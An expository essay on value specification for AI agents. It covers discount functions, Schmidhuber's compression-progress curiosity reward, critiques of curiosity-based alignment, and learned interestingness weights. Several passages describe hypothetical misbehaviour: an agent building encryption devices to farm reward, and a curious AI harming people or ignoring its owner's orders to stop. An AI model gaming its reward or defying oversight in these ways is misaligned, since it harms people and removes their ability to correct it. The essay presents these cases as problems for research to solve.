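# Specifying an AI agent's reward when human values mix curiosity with time-inconsistent preferences

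## Rewards, drives and discounting

Value specification means stating an artificial agent's goals in a form it can optimise. A designer can list tasks and score the agent on each, or give it a single internal drive, such as curiosity, and let it find its own tasks. Moshe Looks (2010) examined the curiosity option in a two-page paper, *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*. The paper starts from an agent that works by itself in a large, complicated environment and seldom gets outside feedback on its performance. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed rewarding such an agent for compression progress, the number of bits it saves in encoding its past experience when its model of the world improves. He also thought that this one drive could explain essential aspects of human art, science and humour.

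Looks thought that an agent driven only by curiosity would not come to value what people value, for two reasons. People care more about learning some things than others, and they discount the future in a way that leads them to use up a pleasure too early, so they come to prefer experiences that hold some of it back. Judging these claims requires a few definitions from reinforcement learning and a little of the economics of waiting.

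### Agents and rewards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical signal. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, describe a loop in which, at each time step, the agent chooses an action and the environment sends back an observation and a numerical reward. The reward function assigns that number to each situation or action. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far, and the agent looks for the policy that brings in the most reward over time.

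"Over time" hides a difficulty. The obvious measure is the plain sum of all rewards, but an agent that runs forever may collect an infinite sum under many different policies, which leaves it nothing to compare. A plain sum also treats a reward a thousand steps away as equal to one available now. The usual remedy, which the economist Paul Samuelson introduced in 1937, is a weighted sum:

$$G_t = \sum_{\tau=0}^{\infty} d(\tau)\, r_{t+\tau}$$

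Here $r_{t+\tau}$ is the reward that arrives after $\tau$ steps, the discount function $d(\tau)$ is the weight the agent gives to that reward, and $G_t$ is the return, whose expected value the agent tries to maximize. This definition is still standard. McGill University (2026) teaches that the value of a state is the expected discounted sum of the rewards that follow it.

An external reward depends on success at an outside task, as when a chess program scores a point for winning. An intrinsic reward depends on the agent's own learning or internal state, as when the same program scores a point each time it gets better at predicting its opponent. Looks drew much the same distinction for people: a scientist may gain fame and fortune from a discovery, but the pleasure of finding the pattern is intrinsic, and compression progress is meant to cover only that pleasure.

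This distinction does not affect the formula for the return, which adds up whatever numbers it is given. A value specification of this kind therefore has two parts that a designer can get wrong separately. The reward function determines what counts as rewarding, and the discount function determines how much a delay reduces a reward's value. Looks's remark that people find some subjects more worth learning than others is a complaint about the reward function. His remark about using up pleasures too early is about discounting, which accounts for most of the mathematics.

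### Three discount functions

Exponential discounting takes off the same proportion for every extra step of waiting:

$$d(\tau) = \delta^{\tau}, \qquad 0 < \delta < 1$$

Hyperbolic discounting falls steeply at first and then flattens out, with $k$ setting how steep the start is:

$$d(\tau) = \frac{1}{1 + k\tau}, \qquad k > 0$$

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting, also known as beta-delta discounting, takes off one lump for not being immediate and is exponential after that:

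$$d(0) = 1, \qquad d(\tau) = \beta\delta^{\tau} \text{ for } \tau = 1, 2, 3, \dots, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1$$

Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak devised the beta-delta form in 1968 to describe how one generation weighs the welfare of the next. *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Laibson, 1997) applied it to conflicts within one person. Laibson liked the form because it has the main feature of the hyperbola and is nearly as easy to work with as the exponential, which it equals when $\beta = 1$.

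The three discount functions differ in the ratio between the weights of neighbouring days. The table uses the parameters from Laibson's graph for the exponential and beta-delta forms, and $k = 1$ for the hyperbola.

| Discount function | Day 1 relative to day 0 | Day 2 relative to day 1 | Day 11 relative to day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, $\delta = 0.97$ | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Hyperbolic, $k = 1$ | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
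| Quasi-hyperbolic, $\beta = 0.6$, $\delta = 0.99$ | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A hyperbolic agent with these parameters gives up half the value of a reward to avoid waiting from today until tomorrow, but only 8 per cent to avoid waiting from day 10 until day 11. Harris and Laibson's *Instantaneous Gratification* expresses the same gap for the beta-delta form as a short-run discount rate of $-\ln \beta\delta$ and a long-run rate of $-\ln \delta$. With the values in the table, these rates are about 52 and 1 per cent per period.

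Economists did not choose exponential discounting on the basis of observed behaviour. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, point out that Samuelson chose it for tractability and stressed how arbitrary his assumptions were. It does arise naturally in some cases. Someone who can borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate $i$ should discount money exponentially, with $\delta = 1/(1+i)$. Lattimore and Hutter note that an agent that faces the same chance of dying at every step, and does not care what happens after its death, will also discount future rewards exponentially.

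### Why a constant ratio keeps preferences stable

Suppose an agent will be able to take a reward $X$ on some date or a larger reward $Y$ one step later, and that $n$ steps remain until the date of $X$. The agent prefers $X$ under these conditions:

$$\text{exponential:}\quad \delta^{n}X > \delta^{n+1}Y \iff X > \delta Y$$

$$\text{hyperbolic:}\quad \frac{X}{1+kn} > \frac{Y}{1+k(n+1)} \iff \frac{X}{Y} > \frac{1+kn}{1+k(n+1)}$$

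In the exponential case $n$ cancels, so the agent applies the same test a year ahead as on the day, and its answer cannot change merely because time has passed. In the hyperbolic case $n$ remains, so the test depends on how far off the choice is. When it is far off, the right-hand side is close to 1, and the agent will take the smaller reward only if it is nearly as large as the bigger one. On the day itself the right-hand side is $1/(1+k)$, and the agent will accept a much smaller $X$. These preferences are time-inconsistent because the agent can later reject a plan it makes now without having learned anything new.

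Miller and Yampolskiy give an example with $k = 1$, so that the weight on a payment $t$ days away is $1/(1+t)$. An agent will have to choose on Tuesday between 16 that day and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday, the 16 is one day away and worth $16/2 = 8$, while the 30 is two days away and worth $30/3 = 10$, so the agent hopes to wait for the 30. On Tuesday, the 16 is available at once and worth 16, while the 30 is one day away and worth $30/2 = 15$, so the agent takes the 16.

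The agent's preference reverses for any Tuesday payment between 15 and 20. By the condition above, on Monday the agent prefers the Tuesday payment only if it exceeds two thirds of 30, which is 20. On Tuesday, the agent prefers the payment if it exceeds half of 30, which is 15.

A beta-delta agent can also reverse itself, but it does so all at once. Before the day $X$ becomes available, it applies the exponential test, $X > \delta Y$, and on that day it applies $X > \beta\delta Y$. With Laibson's values, 0.594 times 30 is about 17.8, so on the day the agent would turn down 16 to wait for the 30 but would accept 18.

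### The condition behind the result

Looks's claim that any discount function other than the exponential leads to inconsistent preferences is true only of an agent that applies the same function of delay at every date. The economist Robert Strotz, who proved the original theorem, called it crucial in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956) that the discount depend on distance from the present and not on the calendar date. His example was a glass of champagne on 26 September. If he gives the day extra weight because it is his birthday, that weight stays the same as the day approaches, whereas a weight that depends on how far away the day is will probably grow. For a plan made in 1956 to remain consistent with his preferences, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 must be the same in 1957 as it was in 1956. A discount function that depends only on delay meets this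 condition only if it falls at a constant rate.

Lattimore and Hutter generalised the theorem by letting the agent use a different set of weights at every date. Such an agent is time-consistent in all environments if and only if the weights it uses at each later date are the original ones multiplied by some constant. The "if" half holds because multiplying every weight by the same number changes every plan's score in the same proportion, so the plans stay in the same order. If the weights must also depend only on delay, moving one day forward has to rescale the whole curve by a constant, so each weight is the same multiple of the one before it and the discounting is exponential.

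Without that added requirement, other forms of discounting are also consistent. An agent that counts every reward in full up to a fixed date and ignores everything after it never changes its plans. Even hyperbolic discounting is consistent if the agent keeps Monday's weights permanently, because on Tuesday it would still value the two payments at 8 and 10. Rasmusen (2008), in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, goes further, arguing that inconsistency comes from measuring time from a moving present rather than from the shape of the curve.

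*Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) defines three properties of preferences, any two of which imply the third. Preferences are stationary if, on any given day, delaying both payments equally does not change their ranking. They are time-invariant if the agent ranks payments at given delays the same way whatever today's date. They are time-consistent if the ranking of two dated payments does not change as the dates approach. The agent who switched to the 16 is time-invariant but not stationary, so it could not have been time-consistent. The agent with a fixed final date is time-consistent but not time-invariant.

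Time inconsistency also arises outside simple choices between two payments. *A Time-Inconsistent Stochastic Optimal Control Problem in an Infinite Time Horizon* (2025) considers an agent that controls a randomly changing system indefinitely, and finds that the problem is in general time-inconsistent without exponential discounting.

### Naive and sophisticated agents

*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) uses two now-standard terms for agents whose preferences will change. A naive agent believes its future preferences will match its present ones, while a sophisticated agent knows exactly how they will differ.

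Given a choice between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday, the naive agent plans on Monday to wait for the 30, so it sees no reason to give up anything for an arrangement that would hold it to the plan. On Tuesday it takes the 16. The sophisticated agent also prefers the 30 on Monday, valuing it at 10 and the 16 at 8, but it knows that it will take the 16. It would therefore give up anything worth less than 2 on Monday to commit itself to waiting. A penalty of slightly more than 1 for taking the 16 on Tuesday would also work, because it would reduce the value of the 16 to less than 15, which is what the 30 is worth to the agent on Tuesday. The agent would then wait and never incur the penalty.

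Strotz called this the strategy of precommitment and said he used it himself. He had his university salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, although being paid over nine would have earned him interest. Where no such device exists, the sophisticated agent uses what he called consistent planning. It discards every plan it knows it will not carry out and picks the best of those left.

Foresight can leave an agent worse off. Suppose the example also offers a payment of 9 on Monday, which ends the choice if taken. The sophisticated agent correctly expects waiting to be worth 8, so it takes the 9. The naive agent wrongly expects waiting to be worth 10, so it turns down the 9 and receives 16 on Tuesday. The sophisticated agent does better by Monday's weights, 9 against 8, but worse by the amount received, 9 against 16. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that this can unravel over many periods,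 because an agent that expects to give in later has reason to give in sooner. When the reward is immediate and the cost comes later, even a tiny bias towards the present can seriously harm a sophisticated agent, while the harm to a naive one stays small. When the cost is immediate the reverse is true, and the naive agent can put off an unpleasant job again and again. An agent that enjoys each discovery as it makes it collects immediate rewards, so knowing about its own bias may not stop it from taking them too soon.

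Naivety can be just as damaging in a machine. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that counts only the rewards within its next two steps, and offer it a prize that grows a little each time it waits. At every step, the agent sees that the prize will be slightly larger at the next one, so it keeps planning to claim it then and never collects anything. An agent that discounts exponentially would pick a time to claim the prize and keep to it. They present this as the worst case, and note that game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead seldom seem to have this problem in practice.

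Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that time-inconsistent preferences might emerge unplanned from an artificial agent's code, that the agent might adopt them from human brains, or that its programmers might choose them. They urge programmers who have the choice to pick a time-consistent discount function. That advice settles how the agent should discount its own rewards, but not what those rewards should be or how it should interpret the preferences of people who discount differently.

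Researchers disagree on those matters. Schmidhuber argues that a single reward for learning is nearly sufficient. Looks would keep that reward but weight it by subject and prefer experiences that pace it. Other designers give the agent several rewards at once. Still others have the agent infer a reward from what people do, which goes wrong if it mistakes their impatience for what they value. The right choice depends on whether a reward for learning captures what people care about, and on whether human impatience is a real preference, a mistake or a product of how experimenters measure it. It also depends on whether an agent working for impatient people should share, serve or correct their impatience.

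## The case for a single drive, and the counterexamples

In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) starts with how physicists work. Newton's law of gravity fits into a short piece of code, and with it anyone can record the fall of many apples in far fewer bits, because the law predicts most of each apple's motion. General relativity saved more bits by explaining observations that had departed from Newton's predictions. Schmidhuber would reward an artificial agent for every such saving, in any part of its experience.

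### How the reward works

The agent stores its entire history of actions and observations. Schmidhuber thinks this is feasible because he estimates that half the capacity of a human brain could hold a lifetime of sensory input at about 100,000 bits per second, enough for a film of reasonable resolution. As the history grows, a compressor looks for regularities that let it encode the history in fewer bits. The compressor could be a neural network that predicts some of the data from the rest. Each improvement in compression earns the agent a reward, and a reinforcement learner picks the actions it expects to lead to more reward.

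In its simplest form, the reward at step $t+1$ is

$$r_{\text{int}}(t+1) = C(p_t, h_{t+1}) - C(p_{t+1}, h_{t+1})$$

where $h_{t+1}$ is the history so far, $p_t$ and $p_{t+1}$ are the compressor before and after its latest round of learning, and $C(p, h)$ is the cost in bits of encoding history $h$ with compressor $p$. Both compressors work on the same history, so the agent earns nothing just because its latest observations happen to be simple. Suppose it needs 10,000 bits to encode a song and, after working out the harmony, only 7,000. It earns 3,000. Once it has nothing left to learn about the song, hearing it again earns nothing.

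There is also a continuous version. The subjective beauty $B(D, O_t)$ of data $D$ to an observer $O$ at time $t$ is minus the number of bits the observer needs to encode the data. Interestingness is the rate at which this beauty grows:

$$I(D, O_t) \propto \frac{\partial B(D, O_t)}{\partial t}$$

The 2008 definition lacks the minus sign, although its examples require one. *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (Schmidhuber, 2010) adds it. Under these definitions, a familiar proof can be both beautiful and boring, because it is already simple and is not getting any simpler.

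Two extreme cases show why the reward depends on the change in the number of bits. An agent that sits in a dark room soon encodes everything it sees in almost no bits, so it has none left to save and gets bored. An agent watching white noise sees something new in every frame, but it gets bored too, because the noise has no regularity it could use to save bits. Schmidhuber's first curious agent, in 1990, earned its reward from prediction errors, and he later pointed out that such an agent may stay wherever noise keeps its errors high. In 1991 he switched to rewarding improvement in the predictions.

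The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues made the opposite choice, proposing that agents act to make their observations predictable. They acknowledged the obvious objection that such an agent should find a dark room and stay in it. Schmidhuber answers that his agent would leave as soon as it had learned to predict the room.

The agent can also learn where it can find new things to learn. In Schmidhuber's toy example, every red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn and every blue box contains noise. After some experience, the agent can tell from a box's color whether it is worth opening, so it always opens the next unopened red box.

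Schmidhuber builds the curiosity drive in to save computation. An ideal reinforcement learner with unlimited computing time would discover curiosity on its own wherever it helped to earn outside rewards. A real agent has limited computing speed and may wait a very long time for an outside reward, so it could waste a huge amount of computation learning that exploration helps. This argument assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help an agent predict the future. In 2008 Schmidhuber explicitly set aside the possibility that curiosity does harm, and in 2010 he conceded that one can always design an environment in which curiosity makes an agent perform worse.

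Another advantage of compression progress is that it depends on what the agent already knows, so the agent moves on to new subjects without a programmer having to revise the measure. Douglas Lenat's discovery program EURISKO, by contrast, used a hand-written measure of interestingness, which fitted less and less well as the program built new concepts out of old ones.

The theory also doesn't need a discount function. Schmidhuber's agent maximizes the undiscounted sum of the rewards it expects during the rest of its life, and Schmidhuber advises avoiding discounting when possible because it distorts the real rewards. Such an agent doesn't have the preference reversals that hyperbolic discounting causes.

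### Science, art and jokes

In Schmidhuber's account, a scientist chooses experiments hoping to produce data that follow a simple, still unknown law, and a discovery is an unusually large reduction in the bits needed to describe the data. An artist does much the same thing less formally. A scientist can write down the new regularity, but someone looking at a painting may feel the progress without being able to say which memories have become simpler.

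A song's appeal depends heavily on the listener. A song that someone has just heard ten times in a row has become too predictable, and one with a wholly unfamiliar rhythm and tonality seems arbitrary. The listener should pick a song with some surprises whose pattern is still quick to learn. Schmidhuber similarly argues that Schönberg's twelve-tone music is less popular than pop because its structure is harder to detect, and that people who have studied its rules tend to like it more.

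A joke combines familiar ideas so that they are shorter to describe together than separately. Schmidhuber connects laughter with the pleasure of learning a skill. When he learned to juggle three balls as an adult, he noticed in the mirror that he grinned whenever he made progress, and he later saw the same grin on his small daughter when she first managed to stand.

Schmidhuber acknowledges that these examples are anecdotes, and he proposed experiments to test whether pleasure peaks when predictions improve fastest. The New Atlantis (2009), which live-blogged one of his talks, objected that people who enjoy a Jackson Pollock painting enjoy the painting itself, not the simple equations that may lie behind it. This objection overlooks that the theory attributes the pleasure to the viewer's learning, not to the equations. But it does raise a difficulty, because the theory implies that the painting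 will stop being rewarding once the viewer has learned its regularities.

Schmidhuber also says that his theory does not cover some pleasures, such as a hot bath that feels beautiful on a cold day or a song that moves someone because it was playing during a first kiss. In his full framework, the agent's reward combines an external part with an intrinsic one, for instance by adding them, and the external part can include rewards for satisfying hunger and thirst. He studies an agent with only the curiosity reward as a special case, to isolate that drive. He therefore claims that one drive explains art and science, but not that an agent needs no other drive.

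### Learning that nobody cares about

Steve Rayhawk found a kind of learning that earns the reward but would interest hardly anyone. He described the thought experiment in 2009 to Looks, who later published it. An agent records a long string of bits from a pseudorandom number generator, a short program that stretches a random seed into a much longer string that looks random. Without the seed, the agent finds no regularity and stores the string bit by bit. Then it looks up the seed, which lets it encode the whole string as the seed plus the generator, and its reward is the number of bits saved. The reward can be made as large as anyone likes by generating a longer string.

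How large it is depends on how the agent counts the cost of a program. Schmidhuber offers two measures. One is the program's length in bits, $l(p)$. The other adds the logarithm of its running time $\tau$:

$$C = l(p) + \log_2 \tau$$

By the second measure, halving the running time is worth as much as saving one bit.

Suppose a short program generates a 2,000-bit string from a seed of $n = 1{,}000$ bits. We can ignore the program's length because it is the same in every case. If only length counts, the agent can compress the string without knowing the seed. It stores the first 1,000 bits of the string and a small program that tries every possible seed until one reproduces those bits, then generates the rest. This takes about 1,000 bits, as does storing the seed itself, so learning the seed gains nothing and Looks is right that the objection disappears.

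If running time counts as well, the long search raises the total. Trying $2^{1000}$ seeds against 1,000 stored bits takes about $1{,}000 \times 2^{1000}$ steps, and the logarithm of that number is about 1,010. Adding the stored bits gives a total of about 2,010. Once the agent has the seed, it needs 1,000 bits of storage and about 2,000 steps, whose logarithm is about 11, for a total of about 1,011. It gains about 1,000 bits, which is $n$.

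Looks put this gain at no more than about $\log n$, or 10 bits. His estimate holds for a string of $2^n$ bits. Writing out such a string takes $2^n$ steps, so the running-time term is about $n$ whether or not the agent has the seed, and the two terms nearly cancel. But nobody could record a string of $2^{1000}$ bits. For any string of 2,000 bits or more that an agent could store, the gain is close to $n$.

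| What the agent counts and can do | Length of string | Cost without seed | Cost with seed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only, search allowed | 2,000 bits | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Length and time, search allowed | 2,000 bits | 2,010 | 1,011 | 999 |
| Length and time, search allowed | 1 million bits | 2,010 | 1,020 | 990 |
| Length and time, search allowed | $2^{1000}$ bits | 2,010 | 2,000 | 10 |
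| Length and time, no search | 1 million bits | 1,000,020 | 1,020 | 999,000 |

The last row is the realistic case. As Schmidhuber says, a practical compressor has to keep up with its observations using a fixed number of instructions per second, so it cannot try $2^{1000}$ seeds. It has to store the million bits uncompressed, and learning the seed then saves nearly all of them. Looks recognized that the theory is meant for exactly these limited agents, and he proposed weighting the reward by subject as a remedy.

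A powerful agent could produce such strings itself. Schmidhuber presented his theory in October 2009 at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. In the question session, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had long argued that AI goals are hard to specify, suggested that an agent with this reward would build devices to generate it. Each device would use a random key to encrypt a very regular stream of ones and zeros, then reveal the key. A million encrypted zeros look like noise and take about a million bits to store. Once the agent has the key, which might be 256 bits long, it can encode them in a few hundred bits plus the decryption program. It can then repeat the process with another device, as it did with the red boxes.

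The two thought experiments use the same mathematics. A common kind of cipher combines the message with a pseudorandom string, so if the message is all zeros, the result is that string. Yudkowsky also predicts how the agent will behave. Science earns the reward too, but a law of nature may take years to find, while a device can deliver a million bits whenever the agent switches it on. An agent that wants as much compression progress as possible therefore has little reason to prefer science.

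Schmidhuber's formula may avoid this problem, because it compares the old and new compressors on the same history, which includes the key once the device reveals it. A compressor that had already learned to look for keys and decrypt whatever came before them would handle the second device without further learning. The old and new compressors would then do equally well, and the agent would get no reward. This works only if the compressor is a general method that the agent applies afresh to its whole history. Under the measures above, the compressor is a program that reproduces one particular history, and Schmidhuber suggests that an old program can deal with new data by storing it raw. In that case the old program still contains the million encrypted bits, and the agent gets the full reward for every new key.

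Looks thanked Rayhawk and Schmidhuber for discussing the paper with him, but Schmidhuber's closest published replies are indirect. One is that a limited compressor will find some patterns hard to detect, which discourages the agent from putting much effort into creating them. This helps against a string whose seed stays hidden, but not when the agent can read the seed.

His emphasis on the individual observer gives him a better reply about people. Nobody can run a pseudorandom generator in their head, so learning the seed doesn't help a person compress the output, and the theory correctly predicts that they will be bored. A computer can run the generator easily. So the thought experiments don't refute the theory as an explanation of human curiosity, but they do show that a machine with the same drive could pursue very different things.

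Schmidhuber has continued to develop the idea. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, ask how an agent can predict which data or tasks will be worth studying further. Schmidhuber and Herrmann, in *Position*, define interestingness as the compression progress an agent can expect if it keeps engaging with something. They prove that this expectation depends exponentially on how recently the last breakthrough came, and report experiments on three kinds of universal computer that agree with the mathematics. Expected compression progress is a useful guide to where learning is likely, but it does not separate the learning people value from the rest. For example, a supply of devices that had just revealed a series of keys would probably look very promising by this measure.

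### Would a curious AI spare humanity?

Elon Musk has made curiosity the basis of a plan for AI safety. When he launched xAI in 2023, he said a maximally curious AI, one trying to understand the universe, would favour people because "humanity is just much more interesting than not". Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) quotes the argument at length. Musk preferred this plan to programming morality into an AI, which raises the question of whose morality to use. He also worried that such an AI could flip to the opposite morality.

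By late 2025, Musk had three principles for AI. He told the podcaster Nikhil Kamath that "truth and beauty and curiosity" were the most important things for AI, according to Newsio's *Elon Musk lists his three most important ingredients for AI* (2025), and ThePrint reported the same three. He argued that an AI without a strict regard for truth would absorb lies from the internet. His argument about human survival still rests on curiosity. In a widely shared video, reported in The News International's *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won't save humanity*, he called a maximally curious AI the safest kind and said that humans are more interesting than gas, dust and asteroids. Musk lists beauty separately from curiosity, whereas Schmidhuber derives curiosity from beauty.

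Schmidhuber's theory offers Musk some support. A civilization keeps producing new science, art and jokes, and an agent that adds up its future rewards without discounting would lose all of that by destroying the civilization. But humanity would have to stay more interesting than anything else the AI could make from the same matter and energy, not just more interesting than rocks.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, doubts that curiosity would protect people even while it lasted. He points out that scientists are curious about fruit flies and often harm them. A curious AI might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness, or make half of humanity suffer as a control group. It might dissect a few thousand people to learn the general principles, then switch to simulations, which take fewer resources. Scientists have built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats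 to see what would happen, and went back to other experiments once they knew.

The rats are a serious problem for Musk because losing interest is part of Schmidhuber's theory. Something is interesting only while the observer is still learning to compress it. Alexander imagines an AI that has studied human flourishing for a thousand years and begins to wonder about sentient lizard-people. Under the formula, it should switch to studying them as soon as it expects to learn more from them per unit of effort. Musk can reply that humans keep changing and so will never run out of surprises, but even if that is true, it does not explain why the AI should let them choose how to change.

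Alexander also doubts that anyone could give an AI the intended kind of curiosity. Training rewards behaviour that looks curious, and many goals could produce that behaviour. An AI that explores jungles and distant moons might really want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, and if it became powerful enough, it could achieve that by emptying the solar system. An AI that equated being interesting with being complex might replace people with random noise.

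A reward for compression progress avoids both outcomes, since an empty solar system is like a dark room and random noise cannot be compressed. Alexander's broader suspicion is harder to answer. He thinks most formal definitions of curiosity can probably be satisfied perfectly by some exaggerated stimulus that people would find very dull. Rayhawk's pseudorandom string is such a stimulus for Schmidhuber's definition.

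For now, Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders. Its owner could tell it to be curious and then tell it to stop if it began vivisecting people, whereas an AI with curiosity as its only goal would have no reason to obey. He shares Musk's unease about building one group's morality into a machine, but thinks that choosing curiosity for everyone also decides the machine's values, and is harder to reverse. He sees little evidence for the fear that a programmed morality could flip, and notes that a programmed curiosity could flip just as easily.

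Musk's position may have changed since. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, wrote in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that Musk no longer seemed very concerned about whether humans survive, as long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent. This is a critic's reading of an interview, but if it is correct, Musk has given up the conclusion that made the curiosity plan attractive.

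### Values without a short formula

Yudkowsky thinks that every proposal of this type will fail for the same reason. Arbital's *Complexity of value* states that if an AI could get no further information from people once its programmers finished it, its goals would have to contain a large amount of data for it to do the right thing, so no short formula would be enough.

The entry begins with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake. The list includes knowledge, beauty and novelty, so Musk's three principles and Schmidhuber's drive each cover part of it. It also includes friendship, freedom, security, self-expression, the just distribution of goods and many other things.

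Someone who favours a single drive will say that the other items are means to it, and a free and peaceful society probably does produce more science than a frightened one. Arbital's answer is that such arguments cover only one way of getting the result. An agent that can only nudge society a little may find that more freedom brings more discovery, but one that can rearrange everything will look for whatever brings the most discovery, and there is no reason to expect that to include freedom. Yudkowsky's devices, for example, produce compression progress without any society.

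The thesis also helps explain why compression progress looks so promising. Arbital argues that finding the truth has a simple core, which is to prefer hypotheses that are simpler and that match the evidence. Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks such as finding fruit and avoiding snakes, and the same brains later worked out general relativity. A drive to compress captures much of that core. Arbital denies that values have such a core, so a formula that works well for learning about the world may give very little guidance on what to do in it.

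Arbital supports its denial that a short formula captures human values partly by counting. Most strings of 1,000 bytes have no shorter description, and only about one in $2^{80}$ can be shortened to 990 bytes, because every bit saved halves the number of strings that can be shortened that much. But this applies to strings chosen at random, and human values did not arise that way. Most possible records of falling apples are incompressible too, yet the records physicists made obey a short law. Counting puts the burden of proof on anyone who offers a short formula for human values, but it cannot show that none exists. The failure of particular formulas, including compression progress, is better evidence.

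Arbital adds that values are fragile, meaning that a nearly correct specification may produce almost nothing of value. An AI might have 950 of the 1,000 bytes that describe a good life and lack only the part requiring someone to be conscious of living it. This shows why the proportion of human values that a formula covers is a poor measure of its safety, although the example is extreme and does not show that most omissions are as harmful.

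One commenter on the entry doubted that the thesis matters much in practice. Even if everyone wanted only diamonds, he argued, people would not be confident enough to commit irrevocably to one exact definition of a diamond, so a single fixed goal would be a mistake anyway. The reply was that the difficulty also affects small requests. An AI asked to paint all the cars pink must somehow know not to fill the galaxy with pink cars.

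The thesis allows a simple design if the simple part is a method for learning what people want. In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky (2011) concludes that building a beneficial AI is a solvable but not trivial problem, and recommends that such an AI learn human values in detail and build on them.

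## Learning rewards that are weighted and paced

Looks makes two amendments to Schmidhuber's reward, weighting and pacing. They need separate treatment because weighting changes what the agent learns about, while pacing changes how fast it takes the reward.

### Weighting progress by subject

The weight is Looks's answer to Rayhawk's pseudorandom string. Progress on the string would count for nothing, while progress on knowledge found in books or on images of human faces would count for something. He thought this somewhat less elegant than Schmidhuber's principle, but perhaps more practical. He gave no formula. One way to write it is to divide the agent's history into subjects and weight the bits saved on each:

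$$r(t+1) = \sum_i w_i \left[ C_i(p_t, h_{t+1}) - C_i(p_{t+1}, h_{t+1}) \right]$$

Here $C_i$ is the part of the encoding cost that belongs to subject $i$, and $w_i$ is that subject's weight. If every weight is 1, the formula gives Schmidhuber's original reward.

The song saved the agent 3,000 bits, and the million-bit string saved it 999,000. If the song has a weight of 1 and the string a weight of 0, the agent earns 3,000, all from the song. A small positive weight on strings is not enough to discourage them. At 0.001, the agent earns only 999 from the million-bit string but nearly 10,000 from a string of ten million bits, so it is better off generating strings again. The agent can make the string as long as its memory allows, so the weight has to be zero or very close to it.

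Someone also has to recognize what the string is. Suppose a program draws faces from a random seed. The agent can produce millions of these pictures, store them using many bits, then look up the seed and save nearly all of those bits. If rewards are weighted by subject, this counts as progress on human faces. So the weights would have to depend on what the agent learns about a subject, not just on the subject itself.

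Dividing the savings between subjects is also hard. Newton's law shortened the records of falling apples and of the planets with the same few symbols. Herrmann and Schmidhuber regard cases like this, where a new object helps the agent compress things it already knew, as the most interesting. If apples have a high weight and planets have none, it is unclear how much credit the law should get. A designer who gives unfamiliar subjects low weights will also discourage the agent from studying the ones that later turn out to explain familiar things.

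Looks traced the weights to human bodies and relationships, and thought they were most obvious in people's interest in faces and in each other. He argued that even music and mathematics grow out of embodied experience, and that only this makes them worth compressing, citing the archaeologist Steven Mithen on music and George Lakoff and Rafael Núñez on mathematics. If he is right, nobody can write the weights down one subject at a time, because a theorem's importance would depend on a long chain of connections to activities like counting and moving about. Looks did not explain how an agent without a body would follow that chain. A hand-written list would also go out of date, as EURISKO's measure of interestingness did.

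### Learning the weights from people

An alternative is to get the weights from what people have written. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) used a large language model to judge what is interesting. People often write about what interests or bores them, so a model trained on much of their text should have learned the difference. The researchers faced much the same problem as Looks. An agent that seeks only learning progress might endlessly rearrange silverware into slightly new configurations, because each one is a new task it can learn.

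Their system keeps two running averages of the agent's success rate on each task, one of which responds more slowly than the other. A large gap between the two means that the agent is getting better at the task or forgetting it, so the system assigns that task more often. The language model then looks at what the agent can already do and sorts the other tasks into interesting and boring. The system multiplies a boring task's chance of selection by 0.001. In outline, if $L_i$ is the priority that learning progress gives to task $i$, the agent practises that task with probability

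$$P(i) = \frac{w_i L_i}{\sum_j w_j L_j}, \qquad w_i = 1 \text{ if interesting, } 0.001 \text{ if boring}$$

This is close to Looks's proposal, except that the weights affect the agent's timetable, not its reward. The agent still earns its reward by completing whatever task the system assigns, so it gains nothing by inventing easy things to learn. Rayhawk's problem therefore does not arise for the agent itself, although it could arise for a program that proposes the tasks.

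The first test was in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft. Zhang and colleagues took 15 tasks they considered interesting, such as making a stone pickaxe, and added 90 boring ones and 1,023 that the agent could never complete. The boring tasks were mostly repetitions, such as collecting seven pieces of wood. The researchers also used BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks made from simple instructions, and AI2-THOR, a realistic simulated kitchen with no limit on the number of tasks. The table gives the median of ten runs.

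| | Random choice of task | Learning progress alone | Learning progress plus judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, all tasks learned | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, interesting tasks learned (of 15) | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter, average success on interesting tasks | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| BabyAI, tasks learned (of 1,364) | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR, tasks learned | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter, the judge helped even with the boring tasks, presumably because an agent that can make a pickaxe has already learned to collect wood. The judge did almost as well as an ideal judge that the researchers built for comparison. It also worked when they made the boring tasks by combining or renaming interesting ones.

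These results show that a language model can detect repetition, which is much easier than identifying what people care about. The researchers decided which tasks were boring, and few people would have disagreed. In the kitchen experiment, GPT-4 proposed new tasks that were meant to be both interesting and learnable, while the comparison agents received random tasks that were usually too difficult. Some of the gap between 13 tasks and 2 must therefore come from difficulty rather than interest.

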